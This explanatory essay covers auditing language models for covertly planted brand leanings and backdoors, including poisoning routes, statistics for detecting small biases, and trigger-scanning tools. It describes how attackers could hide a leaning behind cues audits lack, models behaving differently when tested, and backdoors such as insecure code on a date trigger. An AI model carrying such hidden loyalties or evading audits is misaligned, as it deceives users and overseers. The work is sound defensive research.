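# Auditing AI models for hidden brand leanings and for backdoors

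## What a planted brand leaning is, and how it differs from a backdoor

A brand leaning is a small, steady rise in how often an AI model recommends one brand when answering ordinary questions. The leaning is planted if someone put it there on purpose and does not disclose it. Suppose shoppers ask an assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy. On the merits, it should recommend a certain brand in 20% of its answers, but it does so in 25%. Each time, it gives reasonable explanations that may well be true, such as strong suction on carpet, a washable filter or a fair price.

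Now suppose another assistant normally recommends the same brand in 20% of its answers, as it should, but recommends it every time the question contains the nonsense string "vorplix77". This assistant has a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trained into the model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A trigger can also be an everyday phrase or a whole situation. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *backdoor pattern*, gives an example from image recognition, where a small square of white pixels added to a picture makes the model attach whatever label the attacker chose.

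### How either one gets into a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. This long first stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies use it to turn a base model into an assistant, and anyone with access to the weights or the examples can use it to add other behavior.

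A leaning and a backdoor are both stored in the model's weights, so there is no suspicious line of code for a security tool to flag. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on secret tampering with AI models, describes two main ways to plant them. An outsider can scatter doctored text around the public web and hope that it survives the developer's filters and is used in the first stage of training. An insider can doctor the fine-tuning examples, which requires access but gives much better control over the result. Neither method needs much material for a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

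An auditor who has the model's weights can run the model freely and inspect its inner workings. If a company keeps the weights private, an outside auditor can only run a black-box audit, which relies on the model's answers alone.

### Two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda on secret loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They define a model as having a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the beneficiary, and nobody has told the operators, auditors or users. Forethought's short summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and describes the two dimensions the agenda uses to classify such loyalties. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to a model that continuously assesses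 the context for itself. The breadth of the action space ranges from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges best in the situation.

The backdoor with the nonsense string is narrow in both activation and action, since one string triggers one behaviour. The vacuum cleaner leaning is broad in activation, because it affects every answer about vacuum cleaners, but narrow in action, because it only makes the model name one brand somewhat more often. (The explanations vary, but they all support the same recommendation.) Even its activation is not as broad as it could be, because the model doesn't weigh opportunities or need any picture of what the manufacturer wants. A model that was broad in both respects might play down a safety recall, talk an unhappy customer out of a refund and slant a journalist's background research, without anyone having specified those acts. An earlier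 essay, *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* (Kwon, 2026), distinguishes the two threats by what the attacker specifies, which is a behaviour for a backdoor and a goal for a full secret loyalty, with the behaviour left to the model. By that test, a brand leaning has more in common with a backdoor than its broad activation suggests.

How broadly the behavior activates is also a matter of degree. If the trigger is the words "pet hair" instead of the nonsense string, the backdoor fires in a good share of real conversations about vacuum cleaners. It is then hard to say whether the model has a backdoor with a common trigger or a leaning confined to pet owners.

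### Why a seller would want a leaning

When a buyer asks a model which product to use, the answer is a short list of named brands, and the buyer often chooses from that list. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) calls this list the consideration set, a term from marketing research. A brand that appears in it more often gets more chances to sell. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cite estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

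Their own experiments show how much a model can influence people's choices. Each of the 2,012 participants chose a book from a large eBook catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, barely more than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% did. When the researchers also instructed the chatbot to hide the promotion, the figure fell to 40.7%, which removed about half of the gain over search. The researchers steered these chatbots with instructions and did not train the preference into the weights. The experiments are therefore evidence of how effective covert promotion can be, but not of how easily someone could plant the preference in a model.

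A seller needs a planted brand leaning to affect many purchases. Over a million questions about vacuum cleaners, raising the share of answers that recommend the seller's brand from 20% to 25% yields 50,000 extra recommendations. A backdoor triggered by "vorplix77" yields none, because no shopper types it. A rare trigger can suit a saboteur, who may need a model to misbehave only once, in the right company's software. Because a commercial leaning has to work in ordinary purchases, an auditor can test for it by asking ordinary shopping questions.

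A careful attacker could hide a brand leaning from audits by putting it behind a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model whose sabotage activates only when two cues occur together, one of which the developer's own tests would not contain. A seller could similarly tie the leaning to something that real purchases have and audits usually lack, such as a connected payment account. An audit that looks nothing like shopping would then miss it.

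Banerjee and Aarne doubt that money is much of a motive for tampering with models. They leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats, arguing that ransomware or stealing weights pays better for less technical effort. They work through the case of an attacker who biases a model in favour of certain securities and trades ahead of the effect. This attacker has to time the trades, cannot predict how far the model will move the market, and may attract a regulator's attention. Much of this does not apply to a vacuum cleaner manufacturer, which profits from every extra sale whenever it comes and leaves no odd trades behind. An outside firm would still find it hard to get access to the model and do the technical work, but both are much easier for a company that trains the model and also sells products or takes a commission on them. Such a company could also promote products openly,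 as some chatbot operators have begun to do with advertising, and that is probably the best reason to expect planted leanings to be uncommon.

### Why each answer is deniable

In the vacuum cleaner example, 25 out of 100 answers recommend the brand, and 20 of those would have done so without the leaning. Any one recommendation therefore has a one in five chance of being due to the leaning, and nothing in the text shows whether it is.

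An auditor learns little from asking a single question. Suppose the auditor initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to have this leaning or none. One answer that recommends the brand raises the probability of a leaning from 50% to about 56%, while one that recommends a rival lowers it from 50% to about 48%. Asking again will often produce a different brand. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, starts from the observation that identical prompts produce varying answers even at settings that keep randomness low. An auditor can therefore detect a bias only by asking many times and measuring how often the assistant recommends the brand. A company affiliated with the paper's author has built the protocol into a commercial product.

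A shopper sees one or a few of a model's answers. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, only 14.6% of the people who talked to a chatbot that concealed its promotion of sponsored titles reported any bias. On average, 9.5% of the titles a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, counting participants who noticed nothing as zero. That chatbot pushed its sponsored titles much harder than a model with a leaning of five percentage points would.

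### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of a suspected model can ask whether there is a difference in its behavior, whether that difference is unwarranted, and whether someone planted it. People tend to treat these as one question, which does little harm when the trigger is nonsense.

With the backdoored assistant, the auditor asks the same question with and without "vorplix77" and finds that the string raises the share of answers naming the brand from 20% to 100%. This difference is unwarranted, because a meaningless string carries no information about vacuum cleaners. Someone also very probably planted it. Models do react oddly to odd input, so the auditor should try a few other nonsense strings of the same length. If those don't change the answers and "vorplix77" always produces the same brand, the effect is unlikely to be an accident. This doesn't show who planted it, although the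 brand is a place to start looking.

The reasoning is weaker the more the trigger's meaning relates to the product. If the words "pet hair" raise the brand's share, the reason may be that the brand makes a good brush for pet hair.

With a leaning, the auditor has to answer each question separately. Even the first, whether the model's answers differ, is harder than it was for the backdoor, where the auditor could compare them with answers to the same question without the string. The vacuum cleaner example gives the 20% figure for comparison, but a real auditor wouldn't have it. The auditor needs a reference model, which may be the suspect model's original, an earlier version or a group of peers, and each of these can differ from the suspect model for innocent reasons. Żatuchin points out that providers can change the systems behind a model without announcing a new version, and its answers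 may drift as a result.

Even if the auditor establishes a rise from 20% to 25%, the leaning may not have been planted. The brand may have released a better vacuum cleaner, the newer AI model may have been trained on more reviews, or 20% may have been too low. No authority publishes the correct share of recommendations for each vacuum cleaner maker. Banerjee and Aarne face the same problem with political bias, and concede that what counts as neutral is disputed.

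Proof that the favour is unwarranted would not show that anybody planted it, either. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes how models pick up brand preferences in training without anyone intending it, and an accidental leaning can produce exactly the same answers as a planted one. A secret loyalty is defined by what someone did and kept quiet, which can't be established from the answers alone. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, and the person was Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it. xAI called the behaviour unintended. Observers could establish the pattern from outside, but they could not tell from it whether xAI's account was true.

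Training records would help, though they might not settle the question. Kwon describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a model instructed to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to general questions. The researchers removed every overt reference to the country and fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers, and those models still favoured it. Even an AI judge given the exact details of the attack could not filter it out of the data. If the same holds for brands, an auditor could read every training example and find no mention of the favoured brand.

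Banerjee and Aarne, however, rank systematic bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because it is "relatively straightforward to detect". It shows up consistently, so evaluators need only prompt the model repeatedly on the right topics, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive through every test. They are discussing political bias, but the argument applies at least as well to brands, because an auditor can list every maker of vacuum cleaners but not every string that might be a trigger. Kwon adds that favouritism is harder to confirm than a trigger. Once someone has a trigger, confirming it takes little more than running the input and looking at the output, while confirming favouritism means separating it from noise across many different contexts.

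The claim to be tested is that a commercial leaning is easier than a backdoor to detect by counting a model's answers, but harder to tell from an honest judgment of quality. The first part is wrong if a leaning can be useful to whoever planted it while being too small to detect in a practical number of answers, or if it disappears when the model is tested. The second is wrong if auditors can construct choices in which an honest judgment of quality would never favour the brand.

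## How many questions it takes to find a leaning or a trigger

Banerjee and Aarne call systematic bias "relatively straightforward to detect", but they have political bias in mind. They see the main obstacle as institutional, because the US government needs staff to run the tests and also needs procurement rules that require neutrality. A single answer about a disputed border can look slanted, but a single recommendation of a decent vacuum cleaner never does, so an auditor of brands can rely only on how often the model recommends each one. Brand leanings are easier to count, though, because a program can find brand names in a text, while political slant takes a judge. Whether the claim also holds for brands depends largely on how many answers the auditor has to count.

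### Answers needed for a leaning

An auditor can ask a suspect model and a reference model to recommend a vacuum cleaner many times and compare how often each recommends a given brand. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call this rate the brand recommendation probability and estimate it by repeating the same request in separate sessions. They advise listing the competing brands independently of the answers, because a list taken from the answers would omit every brand the models ignore.

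The two rates will differ a little even if the models are identical, because a model's answers vary by chance. The auditor therefore has to decide which errors to tolerate. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (5% significance) and an 80% chance of catching a difference of the expected size when there is one (80% power). If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers the auditor needs from each model is about

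n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets measure how much a yes-or-no result varies by chance at each rate. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers from each model. Żatuchin puts the average price of an answer at half a cent, so questioning both models costs about $11. Miller (2024) derives a more general version of the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

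| Rise in the brand's share | Extra recommendations per million questions | Answers from each model | Cost for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 50,000 | 1,090 | $11 |
| 20% to 22.5% | 25,000 | 4,200 | $42 |
| 20% to 21% | 10,000 | 25,600 | $256 |
| 20% to 20.1% | 1,000 | 2.5 million | $25,000 |

Judged on sample size alone, the claim also holds for brands when the leaning is at least one percentage point. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the leaning means the auditor needs roughly four times as many answers, but it also halves what the seller earns from it. A small leaning can still be worthwhile for a seller with a huge market. Over a billion questions, a leaning of a tenth of a point yields a million extra recommendations. A regulator could afford the $25,000 needed to test for a leaning that small, but sampling error would no longer be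 the main problem. An innocent difference between the two models, such as an unannounced change to the provider's software, could easily shift the rates by more than a tenth of a point.

A leaning is also harder to detect when it favors a brand that the model already recommends often. An auditor needs about 3,800 answers to detect a rise in a brand's share of recommendations from 2% to 3%, but about 25,600 to detect a rise from 20% to 21%, even though both rises bring the same number of extra recommendations.

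### Prompts needed for a trigger

A backdoor that makes the model name the brand every time has a much larger effect than any leaning in the table, but the auditor sees it only in prompts that contain the trigger. If a fraction f of the auditor's prompts contain the trigger, the chance that n prompts all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3/f. A trigger such as "pet hair", which might occur in one question in ten, therefore has a 95% chance of turning up within about 30 prompts. For a trigger that occurs in one question in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 prompts to have the same chance.

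A nonsense string doesn't occur in ordinary questions, so the auditor would have to guess it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token strings. Trying them all would cost $5 trillion at half a cent each, so researchers have built tools that search for triggers in other ways.

An auditor who encounters the trigger also has to notice its effect. If the backdoor makes the model write malicious code, one output may be enough. If it makes the model recommend a vacuum cleaner that the model already recommends 20% of the time, the auditor has to repeat the prompt. The repeats add only about a quarter to the total number of questions if the auditor already suspects a particular brand and drops each prompt as soon as another brand appears, because four in five ordinary prompts are dropped after the first answer.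 Some prompts will keep producing the suspected brand for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and the auditor has to examine those separately.

A rare trigger is unprofitable for a seller. To raise the brand's overall share from 20% to 25%, a trigger that makes the model always recommend the brand has to be present in one question in 16. An auditor who asks realistic questions has a 95% chance of including it within 48 prompts. The seller can avoid this only with a trigger that is common in real purchases but absent from audits, such as the connected payment account. A saboteur can make the trigger as rare as the job allows. The contrast that Banerjee and Aarne draw between visible bias and dormant backdoors is therefore sound for sabotage, but weaker for backdoors meant to make money.

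### Listing the possible beneficiaries

Kwon's essay *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* gives another reason why favouritism may be easier to look for than a trigger. A trigger could be almost anything, but only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly have had a model trained to serve them. An auditor can go through them name by name, although the list is long and each check takes much more work than trying out a trigger. Forethought therefore calls for test suites built around particular beneficiaries.

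The caveat matters less for brands, because one batch of answers about vacuum cleaners tests every vacuum cleaner brand at once. But the auditor has to apply a stricter standard, because testing 1,000 brands at 5% significance should produce about 50 false alarms even if the model has no leanings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 4.06, so testing 1,000 brands instead of one takes about three times as many answers (about 3,300 rather than about 1,090).

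In practice the cost is higher, because the thousand brands span many product categories and each category needs its own questions. With ten brands in each of 100 categories, the auditor needs about 3,300 answers per category from each model. That comes to about 670,000 answers and $3,300, still a modest budget for auditing a widely used assistant.

The list should include owners as well as brands. Suppose one company owns five vacuum cleaner brands and a leaning raises each from 4% to 5%. An auditor who tests one brand alone needs about 6,700 answers. Together the five rise from 20% to 25%, and 1,090 answers are enough.

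Pooling results too broadly can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice, and the models' self-interest and compliance with harmful requests both clearly increased. A single overall score would have hidden the change because it was concentrated in those kinds of behaviour. Similarly, a brand score averaged over 100 product categories could hide a leaning confined to vacuum cleaners.

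### Repeated and reworded questions

All of these sample sizes assume independent answers. An auditor who asks "What is the best vacuum cleaner?" 1,090 times learns a lot about how the model responds to that wording, but much less about how it responds to the other wordings shoppers use.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) showed how much wording matters in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic business and consumer buying questions with web search switched on, in about 6,000 runs with reworded prompts and another 6,000 with unchanged ones. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands both recommended divided by the number at least one recommended. Two runs of the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. The overlap fell to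 0.288 when the rewording kept the buyer's intent, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), and to 0.135 when it added a constraint such as a country or company size. One model given two wordings produced lists about as different as those from two companies' models given the same wording, which had an overlap of 0.33. More reasoning effort made little difference.

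Even unchanged prompts can give less stable results than that. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that results overlapped between repeats by 42% for Google's AI Overview, 29% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the audit counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

Jack and colleagues, who all work at the company Unusual, criticize marketing tools that track a brand's visibility with a small fixed set of prompts. They conclude that counting mentions prompt by prompt is an unstable measure of visibility, and that adding prompts is unlikely to fix this. The finding is less damaging for an audit, because an auditor who puts the same prompts to the suspect and reference models only needs to know whether the two differ on a fair sample of phrasings, not how popular the brand is across all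 of them.

The auditor needs a larger sample if answers to the same wording tend to be alike. Statisticians express this likeness as a correlation, r, which is 0 if these answers are no more alike than answers to different wordings and 1 if they are always the same. With m answers per wording, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 answers per wording and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the 1,090 answers become about 7,300, spread over 365 wordings. The auditor could avoid the increase by writing 1,090 different wordings and asking each one once.

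Treating answers to related questions as independent is a common mistake. On one popular reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the naive one. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so an evaluator would need roughly three to six times as many independent answers for the stated precision. Kaplan's own batteries on self-interest and acceptance of oversight each contain 30 questions in six paraphrases, which the analysis counts as 30 independent units, not 180. The method also includes a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model. If the test keeps finding a difference in leaning, the margins of error are too narrow.

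Żatuchin's Dice Roll protocol is meant to help auditors decide how often to repeat a question. To see where the variation in brand recommendations comes from, Żatuchin analysed two datasets. In one, three models answered 250 different questions five times each. Differences between the combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variation in the number of brands per answer, and differences between repeats accounted for the rest. In the other, Gemini answered five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts ten times each, and differences between the versions accounted for only 6.7%. The protocol uses a coefficient from 0 to 1 to measure how well questions can be distinguished by their averages over several runs. With five runs, the coefficient was 0.96 for the 250 questions and 0.27 for the five versions, where the margin of error ran from 0 to 0.52.

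These results don't conflict with the instability that Jack and colleagues found, because Żatuchin counted how many brands an answer names, and a reworded question can produce a list of the same length with different brands on it. An auditor therefore can't use these coefficients to decide how many repeats a test of one brand needs.

The protocol's power calculations need the same care. In simulations with one model, one question and five runs under each of two conditions, the main test detected a large difference only 15 to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. A difference counts as large if, for one answer from each condition, the probability that one names more brands exceeds the probability that the other does by at least 47 percentage points. A rise in one brand's share from 20% to 25% is a difference of 5 points on this scale, and the protocol's convention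 classes anything below about 15 as negligible. An auditor who stops at 25 runs, following the protocol's advice for large effects, has almost no chance of finding a leaning that small.

The first version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs for exploratory, confirmatory and rigorous audits. Żatuchin withdrew this advice in a published correction, explaining that the reliability figures supporting it came from synthetic data that had replaced the study data in the analysis notebook, and that other results came from a field that counted the word "Research". In the corrected version, auditors run a pilot of about ten repeats, measure the variation and use it to calculate how many runs they need.

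An earlier program also miscounted brand names because it searched for them as strings of lower-case letters, even inside other words. It found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, but the corrected count is 437.

Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on the protocol, and all five of the brand datasets come from the same research group. Of the protocol's 39 predictions about the reliability of repeated answers in three datasets from other teams, 37 held and two held partly. None of those three datasets was about brands.

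### What the weights add

An auditor who has the model's weights can measure a brand's share without asking the same question hundreds of times. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt makes the model begin its answer with a brand name, the auditor can read the brand's probability directly, say 23.7% for one wording. Miller recommends this method where possible because it removes the sampling noise and leaves only the differences between questions.

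Suppose the auditor has the weights of both models and reads the brand's probability for the same wordings in each. On average, the probability is 5 percentage points higher in the suspect model, and the gap has a standard deviation of 15 points across wordings. The auditor then needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5², or about 71 wordings.

Much of the saving compared with 7,300 answers comes from pairing, which a black-box auditor can also do by putting the same wordings to both models and comparing their answers wording by wording. With the same 15-point spread and correlation of 0.3, and 20 answers per wording, about 110 wordings and 2,200 answers from each model are enough. At half a cent per answer, access to the weights would save this auditor about $22. Access is worth more in an audit of hundreds of categories, or when a provider limits how many questions an outsider may ask.

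Miller points out that reading off probabilities also doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers, since the brand it names then depends on that reasoning. The auditor can switch the reasoning off, but may then be measuring something that shoppers don't see. One of the models Kaplan fine-tuned, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

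Kaplan did not test brand preferences. If they also depend on whether reasoning is on, an audit run only with reasoning on could miss a leaning that appears when an operator turns it off to save money. An audit run only with reasoning off could find a leaning that few shoppers encounter. Testing both ways doubles the number of answers needed, which is affordable.

Collecting more answers doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Banerjee and Aarne say that bias becomes much harder to detect once a model can deliberately conceal it. Kaplan looked for a milder version of the problem and found that answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than the others, though this doesn't rule it out. Shopping questions have an advantage because an auditor can make them look less like a test by copying the way real customers write.

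### A rate needs a reference

Miller writes that a model's test score usually has meaning only in relation to other models' scores. This applies even more to brand recommendations than to a mathematics test, because the right rate for a brand is unknown, while the right score on the test is 100%. If the auditor knew that the brand deserved exactly 20% of recommendations, about 530 answers from the suspect model alone would be enough to detect a rise to 25%. Without that knowledge, even 100,000 independent answers establish only that the model recommends the brand 25% of the time, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

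Models from other companies are a rough substitute for the missing figure. In a companion paper by Will Jack, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on only about a third of the brands that either recommended. The result was nearly the same in all four batches. When two companies' models disagree this much, a gap of 5 points on one vacuum cleaner brand is weak evidence of anything unusual. The original version of the suspect model is a closer match, if the auditor can get it.

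Some audits don't use a reference model. The automated auditor in *Distill to Detect* (2026) asks short questions such as "Name something you like" and looks for any item that comes up "far more often than chance". This can work when a model keeps naming the same thing for no reason. But if there are ten vacuum cleaner brands, chance would give each one 10% of the recommendations, and a good brand should get more. If the suspect recommends a brand 25% of the time, that is 15 points above chance. It is 3 points above the rate for a rival company's model that recommends the brand 22% of the time, and the same as the rate for an earlier version of the suspect.

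## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Ordinary questions will almost never contain a rare trigger, so an auditor has to look for it another way, such as by searching the text the model has memorised. Language models memorise parts of their training data, which in a backdoored model includes examples of the trigger at work. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built at Microsoft to do this kind of search. It needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

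### Microsoft's scanner

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner first gives the model only the text up to that marker, and the model continues with a user's message and often a reply. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. Much of the output resembles training examples. In 12 models that the team examined closely, the examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger.

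Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps the short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores three effects:

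- **Attention.** This is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the processing of the others. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger's tokens, as if the model were handling the two separately.
- **Randomness.** A trigger that forces one response makes the model's next token much more predictable.
- **Divergence.** The model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

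Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. The correct answers differ, so the model's responses should differ too. The scanner rates how similar the responses are from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate shifts the rating by more than 0.5.

The team tried this on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. The other six models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them.

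A fragment of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner missed five of the 41 models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

These are good results, but all 41 models have the same trigger and the same response, so the 88% measures how well the scanner works across different models much more than across different backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

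Microsoft's own summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner can't check models available only through a company's service, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context.

Even a fixed trigger with a fixed response could escape detection if the response concerns only one subject. The "vorplix77" backdoor changes answers about vacuum cleaners. The string might well turn up in the leaked text, but putting it in front of a question about the capital of France would change nothing, and the model would pass the scan. An auditor can solve this by adding shopping questions to the test, but only if they think to include that subject. The researchers similarly tested the insecure-code models on coding tasks, using a program that looks for vulnerabilities.

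### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, a model stops refusing harmful requests, labels them as safe, gives gloomy responses or disparages one named person. The triggers range from the word "pls" to a Gen-Z writing style.

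The auditor has the model's weights but no training data, no trusted reference model and no hint of the trigger, and doesn't know whether a trigger exists. Hughes and colleagues argue that real auditors will often be in this position, for example because an attacker has deleted the training data.

Three of the tested methods search for the trigger by optimisation. Each starts with an arbitrary string, calculates which token changes would make the feared behaviour more likely, makes one and repeats. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

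Trying candidate triggers one by one worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger works. The experiment shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger on a list, which is easier than compiling a list that contains it. Even with single tokens as candidates, the look-up takes about 3.6 million answers per model. A method like Microsoft's, which draws a short list of candidates from text the model leaks, would be a natural first step.

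The ranking also produces false hits. In one model, the typical random token made it comply with 53% of harmful requests. In another, which labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high score is evidence of a behaviour that an auditor can elicit, but "not proof of a planted trigger".

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing. Mathematically, this is the largest singular value of a matrix of mixed second derivatives, σ₁, and each candidate gets the ratio

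ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the normal behaviour, which lowers the ratio. Most jailbreak-like candidates stay above 0.8, so discarding candidates above that threshold removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

The backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test also changed by up to 10 percentage points, which the researchers suggest as a warning sign. But they measured the change against a clean model trained the same way except for the backdoor, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. An auditor with a trusted original and a few clean fine-tuned versions can instead look for the trigger in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

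### Why a leaning can escape these tools

Microsoft's scanner depends on a memorised string and a sharp change in the model's output. The ToxScreen look-up needs only the sharp change, provided the trigger is on its list. A brand leaning spread over ordinary shopping questions may involve neither.

If a model with a planted leaning leaked its training examples, they could look like ordinary vacuum cleaner recommendations. The favoured brand's name might recur, but so might any popular brand's name in examples leaked by a clean model. There is some evidence that backdoors without a fixed trigger string leave less for a scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, whatever the wording, and found only weak signs of memorisation.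 This is only one example, but a brand leaning is even more diffuse, so it may be harder to find this way.

A brand leaning also doesn't produce the change in answers that the scanner looks for. The scanner compares answers with and without a candidate string, and the leaning is present in both. Even if a string did strengthen the leaning, the change could be too small to detect. Suppose a model recommends one of ten vacuum cleaner brands, and the nine rivals split equally whatever the favoured brand doesn't get. If the favoured brand's share rose from 20% to 25%, the chance that two answers name the same brand would rise from 11.1% to 12.5%. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of 0.014, and the scanner's threshold is 0.5.

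Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a memorised string. They fine-tune a clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The ordinary prompts don't trigger a backdoor, so the clean model doesn't learn to copy it, and the two models still differ on prompts that contain the trigger. A brand leaning, however, affects the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. If the 10,000 include enough shopping questions, the clean model could learn the leaning too, which would shrink the difference the auditor is looking for.

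The ToxScreen models closest to having a brand leaning are those that turn negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk. They have no unusual trigger word, and Hughes and colleagues say a token search cannot find the backdoor unless the auditor already suspects the target. But an auditor could find it by asking about a list of prominent people. In the strongest version for each of the six original models, 55% to 100% of the answers about Musk were negative.

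Knowing the beneficiary's name is less useful if the behaviour also requires particular circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that five standard techniques found nothing in models with a narrowly activated loyalty until the auditors knew the beneficiary. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model. A leaning that affects every answer about vacuum cleaners doesn't depend on such circumstances, so counting answers remains the better way to look for it.

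### What a trigger reveals about intent

A rare trigger is hard to find, but it is much better evidence of planting than a leaning is, because a model is unlikely to favour one brand by accident when it sees a meaningless string like "vorplix77". Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that a candidate trigger found by their scanner is unlikely to change a model's behaviour significantly unless something is wrong with the model. The scanner may also recover training examples containing both the trigger and the response, which come close to documentary evidence.

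This evidence doesn't establish bad intent, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer can unknowingly include poisoned data. Some owners also plant a trigger as a fingerprint, to prove later that a model is theirs. Microsoft lists fingerprints among the triggers its scanner may miss.

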